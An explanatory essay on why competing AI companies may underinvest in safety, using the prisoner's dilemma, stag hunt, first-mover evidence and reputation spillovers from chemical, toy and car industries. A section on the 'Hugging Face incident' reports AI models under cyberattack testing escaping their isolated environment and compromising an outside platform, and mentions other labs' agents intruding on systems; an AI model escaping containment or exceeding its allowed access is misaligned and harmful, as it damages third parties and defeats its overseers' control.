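# Why competing AI companies may underinvest in safety: individual incentives to deploy quickly and the sector's long-term interest

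## What makes safety a collective-action problem?

AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and much of that competition is about speed. A company that releases a capable model early can win users before its rivals have anything comparable. Safety work (testing, safeguards, safety research and delaying a release) reduces the chance or severity of harm, but it costs money and slows the company down. How much safety work a company does depends partly on what it expects its competitors to do.

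Suppose two companies have models of about equal quality, and each can release now or spend three more months on tests. Whether both test or both skip the tests, they reach the market together and divide the customers in much the same way. Testing delays both releases by three months but makes both products less likely to fail badly, so both managements may well prefer that both test. But a company that tests while its rival releases loses three months of sales and perhaps its place in the market, and each management knows that the other faces the same risk.

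Social scientists call a situation a collective-action problem when all members of a group would do better if all held back, but each expects to do better by not holding back. People in the AI industry describe their own position similarly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier labs, which build some of the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts safety work in response to its rivals' cuts.

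### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, to AI companies. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. In the paper, a company *cooperates* if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work and *defects* if it lets that level drop. Two companies that cooperate by testing thoroughly can still compete on price, quality and research.

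Two companies with two options each can produce four outcomes. The table shows one company's payoff in each, and its rival has a matching set.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

Each company gets *a* if both test and *d* if both rush. If only one tests, it gets *b* and its rival gets *c*. These are expected values as the company sees them, so they already include the chance of an accident and the harm it would do to the company.

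Suppose c is larger than a, a larger than d, and d larger than b. Then a company does better by defecting whatever its rival does. It gets c instead of a if the rival is cautious, and d instead of b if the rival is hasty. Both companies therefore defect and get d, though both would have got a by being cautious. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied the game in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story that gave it its name, in which a prosecutor separately offers two prisoners leniency for confessing. Joint defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

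Now suppose a is larger than c and everything else is unchanged. A company that is sure whether its rival will be cautious or hurry then does best to do the same. This is the *stag hunt*, which takes its name from Rousseau's image of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, joint cooperation and joint defection. Both players prefer joint cooperation, but they may fail to reach it if neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

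Both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt count as collective-action problems here, but only the prisoner's dilemma meets the philosopher Jon Elster's stricter definition, which requires that each party do better by defecting "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues require only that each party do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do, so a stag hunt between companies that distrust each other also qualifies.

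### Five things that make cooperation pay

A company rarely knows what its rival will do. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival's cooperating. Cooperation then has the higher expected value when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

or, with the terms rearranged,

p·(a − c) > (1 − p)·(d − b).

The left side of the inequality is what the company gains by being cautious when its rival is too, weighted by the chance that the rival is cautious. The right side is what it loses by being cautious alone, weighted by the chance that the rival is not. The inequality has five quantities, so there are five ways to change which side is larger, and Askell and colleagues name each one.

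A larger p means *high trust*, a larger a means *shared upside*, and a larger b means *low exposure*. Customers who pay more for safe products raise a. When b is larger, a company loses less by being cautious while its rival is not. If a careful company attracts better staff, for instance, its b rises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice after a few candidates told them this. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible.

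*Low advantage* is a smaller c, the prize for rushing past a rival that has stopped to test. A fine for the company that rushes would shrink it; a close race enlarges it, because a small gain in speed can then change who leads. *Shared downside* is a smaller d. The worse both companies expect joint haste to turn out, the less each loses by being cautious alone. (A footnote in the paper gives the directions for b and c the wrong way round. The inequality settles the matter.)

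Unlike the other four, trust is a belief about the rival, but it changes with them. A company that sees its rival has less to gain from rushing has reason to think the rival is more likely to hold back, which also raises p. Similarly, a company that distrusts its rival is more likely to rush, which gives the rival reason to distrust it in turn.

### What trust can and cannot do

To illustrate how much depends on c, suppose each company gets 10 if every company is cautious, 4 if every company rushes, and 0 if it alone is cautious.

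| Game | a | b | c | d | Cooperation pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 | p > 4/7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | never |
| The same, with a penalty of 4 on lone defection | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | p > 2/3 |
| The same, with a penalty of 4 on every defection | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | p > 0 |

In the stag hunt the inequality becomes 10p > 7p + 4(1 − p), which holds when p exceeds 4/7, about 57 percent. Managers who don't know what their rival will do, and put the chance that it tests at one half, will therefore rush, even though both companies would be better off if both tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general test: defecting is the safer bet whenever c + d exceeds a + b, and here 11 exceeds 10. Each company lacks assurance that the other will test. If each can show the other that its tests are under way, p rises above the threshold and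 both cooperate without a fine or a regulator.

If c, the payoff from defecting against a cautious rival, rises to 12, assurance no longer works. Even a company certain of its rival's caution will defect, because defecting yields 12 and caution yields 10. More trust narrows the advantage of defecting from 4 when p is zero to 2 when p is one, but never eliminates it, so someone has to change the payoffs to make caution the better choice.

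One way to change the game is to penalize defection. Taking 4 away from a company that defects alone lowers c to 8, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a threshold of 2/3. Any penalty above 2 would have changed the game, but with a small one, each company must be very confident that the other will cooperate. The same penalty of 4 is much more effective if it also applies when both companies defect. Then d drops to zero, and cooperating is better than defecting at any p above zero.

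So trust alone can solve a stag hunt but not a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues add that anything that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

Trust can also backfire. Two reckless releases might be so bad for both companies that each would rather be the only cautious one. This is the case if b is 5, while c is still 12 and d is still 4. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other. Cooperation is then the better choice only if p is below 1/3, so a company that trusts its rival to be careful will hurry.

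### Which game are AI companies in?

Askell and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI development will produce a collective-action problem, and how bad one would be. The answer depends on how much of the risk companies expect to bear themselves.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates the problem with a laboratory game in which players choose safe or unsafe development each round. Leaving risk aside, a round pays each player 2 points if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. Both players therefore prefer a round in which both are unsafe, which makes the game a *Deadlock* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But the risk of losing their winnings accumulates over the race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each in total, while two who are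 always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the probability that they keep their winnings. If the accumulated risk exceeds 9 in 68, or roughly 13 percent, both do better when both are safe, and they face a real dilemma. Below that figure, they have no common interest in safety for an agreement to protect.

The security dilemma, in which each state arms because it fears the others, can likewise be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it both ways, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) classes an AI race between nations as a stag hunt because its estimates of catastrophic risk and the benefits of cooperation make joint restraint worth more than racing alone. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or the prize for winning enormous, would assign different payoffs and get a prisoner's dilemma.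 Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies can restrain themselves is over whether the value of joint restraint (a) exceeds that of racing alone (c).

### The company, the sector and the public

The table contains only the companies' payoffs. Nobody else appears in it, and so "cooperation" can be good or bad for everyone outside.

A price war is also a collective-action problem. Each company cuts its price to win customers from the other, and both end up earning less. But customers benefit, and antitrust law exists largely to stop companies from agreeing to keep prices up. Cuts in safety work are different because of *externalities*, the effects of a decision on people other than the one who makes it. When a car's brakes fail, the victim may be a pedestrian who never bought the car. A race to the bottom on safety can leave companies with riskier products than they wanted and also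 expose the public to harm. In that case, both the sector and the public gain if the race stops.

The companies and the public may not want the race to stop at the same point, however. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can race ahead or hold back while a possible disaster threatens them both. The model counts the disaster only as the end of the firms' own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also took society's losses into account. Two firms can therefore settle on a pace that is right for their profits but too fast for everyone else. In the more extreme case of Deadlock, the companies are content to rush together, so they have no collective-action problem among themselves, but their haste may still be a serious problem for the public.

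Companies in a sector have also agreed on standards that suited them and hurt the public. According to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021), the German carmakers BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen met frequently between 2009 and 2014 to discuss the technology for removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and colluded not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's antitrust chief, said they had the technology to do better, as quoted in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). In the terms of the table, the carmakers cooperated, but the result was dirtier air than competition might have produced.

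This ambiguity affects proposals for *pacing*, which means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than one could. Unlike an agreement to run certain tests, which leaves companies free to compete on everything else, an agreement on speed restricts something that customers pay for. In September 2026, days after the heads of several leading AI companies publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged illegal agreement. The subscribers argue that coordinated restraint reduces the value of what they pay for, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but a prisoner's dilemma discourages companies from doing that.

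People who never use a chatbot gain nothing from faster upgrades but may still suffer from an accident. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed the slowdown. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The pace he wants may still be right for the public, but agreement among the companies is weak evidence that it is.

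### Where the table is too simple

More than two companies develop frontier AI, and each additional rival makes it harder to be confident that all the others will hold back. Suppose a single defector is enough to remove the benefit of joint caution for everyone. With the stag-hunt payoffs above, a company facing four rivals who decide independently does better by holding back only if the chance that all four do the same exceeds 4/7. Each rival must then be about 87 percent likely to hold back, compared with about 57 percent when there is only one rival.

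The table also shows a single, simultaneous choice, whereas real companies interact repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier choices, which generally helps cooperation. Askell and colleagues therefore expect the table to be too pessimistic. They also deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make it true.

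It is less clear whether other simplifications make the problem look better or worse than it is. Safety work comes in degrees, since a company can run half the tests or run all of them badly. A company can also defect unintentionally, by underestimating how dangerous its model is and cutting work that it wrongly thinks is unnecessary. Penalties do little to prevent this because the company doesn't believe it is defecting, but better information might help more. Rivals may also be unable to tell whether anyone has broken an agreement. If one company tests for eight weeks and the others for twelve, but they never agreed on how much testing is enough, it is unclear whether the first company has broken the agreement and whether the others should respond.

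## What does a company gain by deploying first, and what does caution cost it?

Two AI companies may face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending largely on how much one gains by releasing while the other is still testing. If customers return once the careful company catches up, the gain is a few weeks of extra sales. The gain is much larger if the early company keeps those customers or uses its head start to build the next model sooner.

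Economists call a lasting gain from being early a *first-mover advantage*. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traced it to three sources: technological leadership, acquiring scarce assets before rivals do, and the costs buyers face when they switch suppliers. Their later review, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), lists a fourth, network effects, which make some products more valuable as more people use them.

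### Why it can pay to be early

Switching costs in AI come from the work customers do to adapt to a model. A bank that has adjusted its instructions to one model, checked the results and trained its staff must repeat some of that work if it switches to another. The scarce assets in AI are chips and researchers. Askell and colleagues note that early access to hardware, data or talent becomes an advantage if these run short, and a company with a popular product can more easily raise money for them.

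A released product also gives the company data about how people use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies one area where such data could give companies with private models a clear technical edge, because they may be able to train directly on users' feedback.

Companies have also begun to gain an advantage by using their own models in research. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), citing an Anthropic report, writes in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* that Anthropic's model Claude could lead under 1 percent of AI research and development by itself in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. But a company gets this benefit as soon as the model works, even if it never releases the model. The benefit is therefore a reason to develop models quickly and use them internally early, and a rule that only delayed public release would not remove it.

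### Why it can pay to be late

Followers can copy the company that deploys first. Lieberman and Montgomery's 2012 review cites studies by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and that they duplicated 60 percent of such innovations within four years. AI companies have sometimes caught up much faster. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's composite score in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

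Followers also learn which products customers want and which designs fail, without paying for the experiments. They know more about how regulators will treat the product. Pioneers may be slow to adapt because they have invested in older equipment or don't want to undercut a product that still sells. Askell and colleagues accept that the advantages of following may outweigh those of being first, which would make a race to the bottom less likely.

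### How pioneers have fared

Much of the early evidence for a first-mover advantage came from PIMS, a database in which managers described their own businesses. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of about 29 percent. But managers classified 52 percent of the businesses as pioneers, sometimes several in the same market, and the database left out companies that had failed.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead used publications from the time to work out which companies had sold first in 36 product categories. They found that 47 percent of these pioneers had failed and only 11 percent still led their markets. Their average market share was 10 percent, counting the failures as zero. Of the companies that led during a market's early growth, only 8 percent failed and 53 percent still led, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.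 Golder and Tellis think these companies succeeded because they spotted an opportunity and committed large resources to it.

Whether first movers appear to have an advantage depends partly on how researchers define the market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower in copiers, while Lieberman and Montgomery count it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. The result also depends on how researchers measure success. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, a 1997 study by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon found that researchers were far more likely to detect an advantage if they measured market share. The advantage disappeared without that measure and several other design choices that VanderWerf and Mahon questioned. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that pioneers earned higher profits for 12 to 14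 years and lower profits after that.

Still, some pioneers do gain. In money-market funds, which are easy to imitate, the first fund of a kind held 29.2 percent of its market on average, the second 19.2 percent and the third 5.7 percent. The advantage seems to last longest where technology and demand change slowly. European mobile operators that pioneered second-generation networks lost their lead in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) found that pioneers with weak technology were less likely to survive than companies that responded later or stayed out of the new product generation.

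According to Lieberman and Montgomery, followers overtake a pioneer most easily when products improve quickly and customers largely agree on which is better. Both conditions hold for much of the AI market. ChatGPT's history since OpenAI launched it in November 2022 is mixed evidence. Its market share fell below 50 percent for the first time in 2026, with consumers increasingly choosing Google's Gemini (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Yet OpenAI had kept a majority for more than three years, and ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users.

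These studies mostly concern entry into a new market, where companies often arrive years apart. The leading AI companies are all in the market already, and compete to release the next generation of models a few weeks sooner.

### How long a lead lasts in AI

One way to measure a lead is by how soon a comparable *open-weight* model appears, meaning one that anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. It matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grew because no better open-weight model followed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

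Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may better reflect the lead that customers notice.

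Among the closed models, the lead is shorter and harder to define. OpenAI and Anthropic together released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, an average of one every 19 days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Raschka's index in early December. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), it had ranked seventh a few weeks earlier on Arena, a site where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 24 points higher there, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 53 percent of direct comparisons with Claude.

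Customers change models quickly too. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models have a half-life of six weeks on Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications, and that most of its AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. But a customer who moves from one Claude model to the next is still Anthropic's customer, so these figures overstate how easily a company loses customers.

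In spending records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards to American businesses, Anthropic led OpenAI by 41 percent to 39 in May 2026, but OpenAI had narrowed the gap by August, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Begeek describes businesses as switching readily in response to performance, price and restrictions on data. Analysts relied on such records because neither company disclosed its finances, according to Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026), but Ramp's customers may not be typical.

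Price changes make it hard to tell how much of any shift a particular release caused. When OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on September 22, 2026, OpenAI halved its price and Anthropic charged 40 percent less than it had for its previous version.

### Does a short lead make speed worth less or more?

One argument is that a three-month lead is hardly worth taking risks for, since rivals will soon erase it. Another is that a company with only three months to profit from its lead would lose too much by spending one of them on tests. Both can be right, because a short lead can be worth little in total even though a month of testing uses up a third of it.

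Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million a week while its model is the best available, and a rival will match the model on a fixed date. A 13-week lead is then worth $130 million, and a 52-week lead $520 million. Four more weeks of testing would cost $40 million in either case. A shorter lead is worth less in total, but each week of delay still costs $10 million until the lead is used up. The company should therefore consider the total when deciding whether to compete at all, and the weekly figure when deciding whether to extend its tests.

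Good substitutes reduce that figure. Mozilla found an open-weight model that cost 30 percent as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a widely used index. Interconnects argues, however, that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so many people continue to pay for them.

The weekly figure also leaves out any benefits that outlast the lead. Samsung led several generations of memory chips by reinvesting the high profits it made early in each one, when it had little price competition. If a lead in AI works the same way, a lost week costs more than a week's revenue. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies always have some reason to hurry.

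A company can probably recover much of the commercial loss from a short delay, since customers who leave within weeks can return as quickly. Losing the research advantage is more worrying because, if a model speeds up work on its successor, a company that starts using it later also starts the next round of development later.

### What caution costs

The Vercel figure gives a rough estimate of how much use a model loses if its release is delayed. If a model's use halves every six weeks because rivals keep releasing better ones, and those releases come on the same dates whether or not the company waits, a two-week delay loses about 21 percent of the use the model would ever have had. A four-week delay loses 37 percent, and a twelve-week delay 75 percent. These losses are close to a worst case, because much of the decline comes from companies replacing their own models, and customers may stay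 with the company's older version while they wait for the new one.

Tests and monitoring also take computing power and skilled staff that the company could have used for something else. Running the same tests takes about as much of both for a model with a million users as for one with a billion, so testing uses a larger share of a small company's resources. The resources needed for monitoring, however, grow with use.

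Safeguards can also lose a company business when they block harmless requests, because a user who is refused can try a competitor's model within a minute. The company loses less if the competitor blocks the same request, so a filter costs a company less when its competitors use it too.

Caution sometimes means selling a weaker product or giving one up. Askell and colleagues mention a speed limit on self-driving cars, and a company that declines to build a facial recognition system because the system could harm civil liberties. They doubt that companies will always recover these costs through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

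Some safety work doesn't delay a release. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators take up staff time and may see trade secrets, but they can do much of their work while development continues.

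### When safety work brings in business

A coding agent that never deletes files without permission is both safer and more useful. Work on reliability can therefore pay for itself, especially when customers would be harmed by a mistake. A hospital or bank that answers to a regulator for its software may be unable to buy a model without evidence of how it performs, and a company that has tested its model can compete for that contract. Begeek reports that businesses pay attention to data restrictions, which suggests that some already choose suppliers partly for reasons like these.

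This works best for risks that customers can see and that affect them. A safeguard against helping someone make a biological weapon mainly protects people other than the customer. The customer may notice it only when it blocks a legitimate question about biology.

### Investors and the stock market

A planned stock-market listing can make even a short delay in releasing a product expensive. Suppose investors value a company at 20 times its annual revenue. If the delay lowers its annual revenue by $100 million and investors assume the loss is permanent, the company's value falls by $2 billion. The revenue may recover within months, but by then the company will have sold its shares at the lower price.

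Slower market growth would add to the pressure. Business spending on AI rose 1.65 percent in October 2026, equivalent to about 22 percent a year, according to Ramp data in Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. A company that has promised investors much faster growth has to take customers from its rivals or find them elsewhere.

In September 2026, ABC News described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing toward what could be record-breaking stock market listings. OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts. This is the company's own explanation, and poor market conditions can also lead a company to wait. Whatever the reason, postponing a listing removes one deadline. A listing can also encourage caution, since a serious accident just before the sale would lower the share price.

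## What does the whole sector lose when one company's product fails?

A serious accident can also lower the share prices of companies that had nothing to do with it. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) recounts that insurers then became warier of any business connected with chemicals, including those that posed no hazard to the public. The effect of one company's failure or success on its competitors is called a *spillover*. Spillovers give a sector a long-term interest in safety that can be much larger than any single company's.

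### How companies come to share a reputation

Outsiders see little of a company's safety work, so they judge it partly by the record of similar companies. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models this. Members of a group deal with a series of partners, who know only some of each member's past behaviour. If partners knew everything, they would judge each member separately and the group's reputation wouldn't matter. Because they know something, a member can still improve its own reputation by behaving well, which would be impossible if they knew nothing.

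In Tirole's 1993 version of the model, some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the damage to their own reputation. Each partner offers a member either a valuable task or a lesser one where cheating would do less harm. A hospital makes a similar choice when it decides whether an AI system may order medicines or only draft letters.

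Partners offer the valuable task to any member of a trusted group whom they have not caught cheating, so members benefit from keeping a clean record. In a distrusted group, partners offer the lesser task even to members with clean records. Members then gain less from being honest, so the undecided ones cheat.

Tirole also considers a single period in which cheating pays unusually well. The undecided members cheat, which stains their records and gives them less reason to behave well later. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but partners can't tell them from the others. If partners stay suspicious long enough, the newcomers cheat too, and the group never recovers. One period of strict enforcement doesn't repair the damage. Tirole gives this difference between losing trust and regaining it as an example and doesn't claim that it holds generally.

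A bad shared reputation can therefore make a race to the bottom worse, because careful companies earn less from being careful. This effect is probably weaker in AI than in Tirole's main case, corruption among officials, because there are only a few frontier labs and most customers know them by name. But customers can know a company's name and still know little about how it runs its internal tests.

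### What accidents have cost competitors

Barnett and King measured spillovers with an *event study*, which compares a share's price just after an event with the price expected without it. They followed the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. All 92 accidents involved injuries or deaths. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

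An average accident, with three or four injured employees, lowered the share price of the company at fault by about 1.4 percent. Before Bhopal, the share prices of other companies in the same line of business fell by about 0.3 percent after such an accident. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, they fell by about 1.1 percent, nearly as much as for the company at fault. The comparison with the years before Bhopal is the weaker part of the study because only 4 percent of the observations come from that period.

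After 1989 the spillover almost disappeared. The industry's trade association had started a programme called Responsible Care, under which companies opened their plants to visitors and told neighbours about the risks. Nobody outside the industry certified that members followed the rules, and earlier studies found that members did not cut pollution any faster than other companies. Yet an accident at a member company now did less harm to the rest of the industry. Barnett and King think the information reassured people. The result suggests that a sector can repair its reputation without becoming much safer, although the earlier studies measured pollution rather than accident risk.

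One company's failure can reduce its competitors' sales far more than their share prices. In 2007 American regulators recalled over 200 toys and other children's products, mostly because of lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found large losses among manufacturers that had recalled nothing. In the 2009 version of their study, these manufacturers' Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys were about 25 percent below their 2005 level. There was no toy market without recalls for comparison, so part of the fall may have had other causes. A general drop in consumer spending is an unlikely one, because video game sales rose about 43 percent in 2007 and book sales held steady.

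The scandal over Volkswagen's diesel emissions in 2015 hurt other German carmakers. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that buyers valued these companies' cars $2,057 less on average, and that their annual sales fell by 34.6 percent. Buyers apparently judged German carmakers as a group. That judgment was partly right, because BMW and Daimler had colluded with Volkswagen over cleaning diesel exhaust, but buyers could not have known about the collusion in 2015.

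Air crashes are the main counterexample. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that an airline that crashed lost few or no passengers before deregulation, with weak signs of a response afterwards. Its shares fell, but by very little compared with the total cost of the crash to society. The average loss in share value was $4.5 million, according to Moses and Savage in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*. If the airline at fault loses so little, its rivals have little reason to fear that the crash will hurt them through a shared reputation.

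Familiarity may explain part of the difference. Barnett and King cite work by Slovic and Weber on why a train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm, while a small incident in a poorly understood system can cause a great deal. People know that trains sometimes crash, so they learn little from another wreck. They are much less familiar with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

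### When rivals gain from a failure

When a company's product fails, the customers who leave may go to its rivals. Suppose the company has 40 of every 100 customers in the market and loses ten, of whom eight switch to rivals and two leave the market. The rivals gain customers overall if the failure frightens away fewer than eight of their original 60, or about 13 percent of them.

Which effect is larger depends on what the failure reveals and whether customers can do without the product. The toy recalls cast doubt on manufacturing in China, which much of the industry did, whereas a failure that customers can trace to one company's carelessness gives them a reason to switch to another. A parent can give a book instead of a toy, but a bank that has built its work around AI is more likely to change suppliers than to stop using it.

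A competitor's failure can hurt even the company that seems most likely to benefit from it. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares fell by more than the recalling company's own, according to a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman that Barnett and King cite. Share prices reflect both the harm to General Motors and any customers it gained, so investors evidently expected the harm to be greater.

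Regulation is harder for rivals to escape, because governments often write rules for a whole industry. The US government could not tell which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. Even a careful company that wins customers from a careless one can face the same new rules or fees.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. While looking for answers to the test, the models left their isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that ran without the safeguards the company uses in its public products. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over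 six days, according to an investigation by the research institute METR described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI's clearest loss was time. It paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to safety and security. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind of training. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Eight days later it still released a major new product, GPT-6 Astra.

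There is little sign that customers left in large numbers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Ramp's records of business spending show OpenAI gaining on Anthropic that summer, though figures up to August would miss customers who left later.

OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident pointed to risks that would need the whole industry's attention. Union Carbide's chairman had likewise called the Bhopal disaster "an industry issue". OpenAI had a point, although a company that has just failed has an obvious motive for saying this. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organizations' systems in 2026. Customers would therefore have been right to take the incident as a warning about AI agents in general.

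In September the heads of OpenAI's main rivals joined it in calling for a slowdown, and AI stocks fell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes the fall to the prospect of slower development. The fall came almost eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so it is a poor measure of what the incident cost the sector.

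The effect on public opinion is also hard to isolate. Hendrix reports five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, so they don't show how much opinion changed after July. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations names the incident as one of three causes of a shift in opinion. The others are evidence that people had tried to use Anthropic's Claude for research that could help build biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience with AI.

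The public wants more regulation, but the federal government has resisted calls to slow down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. After the toy recalls, by contrast, Congress passed a new product safety law within about a year.

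### Why a shared loss does not make each company careful

Imagine five AI companies of equal size. A failure at any one of them would cost each of the five $2 billion in lost sales and new regulation, and people outside the sector $50 billion. The table shows how much it is worth spending on a precaution that lowers the chance of such a failure by one percentage point.

| Whose losses count | Cost of a failure | Worth spending |
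|---|---|---|
| One company's | $2 billion | up to $20 million |
| All five companies' | $10 billion | up to $100 million |
| The companies' and the public's | $60 billion | up to $600 million |

If the precaution costs $50 million, no company will take it on its own, because it would spend $50 million to save itself $20 million. If all five took it, each would spend $50 million and save $100 million. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each suffers from every failure. If the precaution cost $300 million, it would not be worthwhile for the sector even if the companies acted together, though the benefit to everyone, including people outside the sector, would be twice the cost.

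A rival's accident hurts even a careful company, because a company's caution protects it only from the part of the risk that it creates itself. In terms of the payoffs in the first section, the accident lowers b, the payoff from being cautious alone, as well as d, the payoff when both companies rush. The shared loss therefore discourages haste less than it would if it lowered only d.

A company has more reason to be careful if it loses more than its rivals when it is at fault. In the example, an additional loss of over $3 billion for the company at fault would make the $50 million precaution worth taking. Judging by the chemical industry's figures, this additional loss can be small. If one of ten equal-sized companies caused an accident and lost 1.4 percent, while each of the others lost 1.1 percent, it would bear only about an eighth of the total loss.

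The public's share of the harm is harder to estimate, but experts expect it to be large. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-setting bodies.

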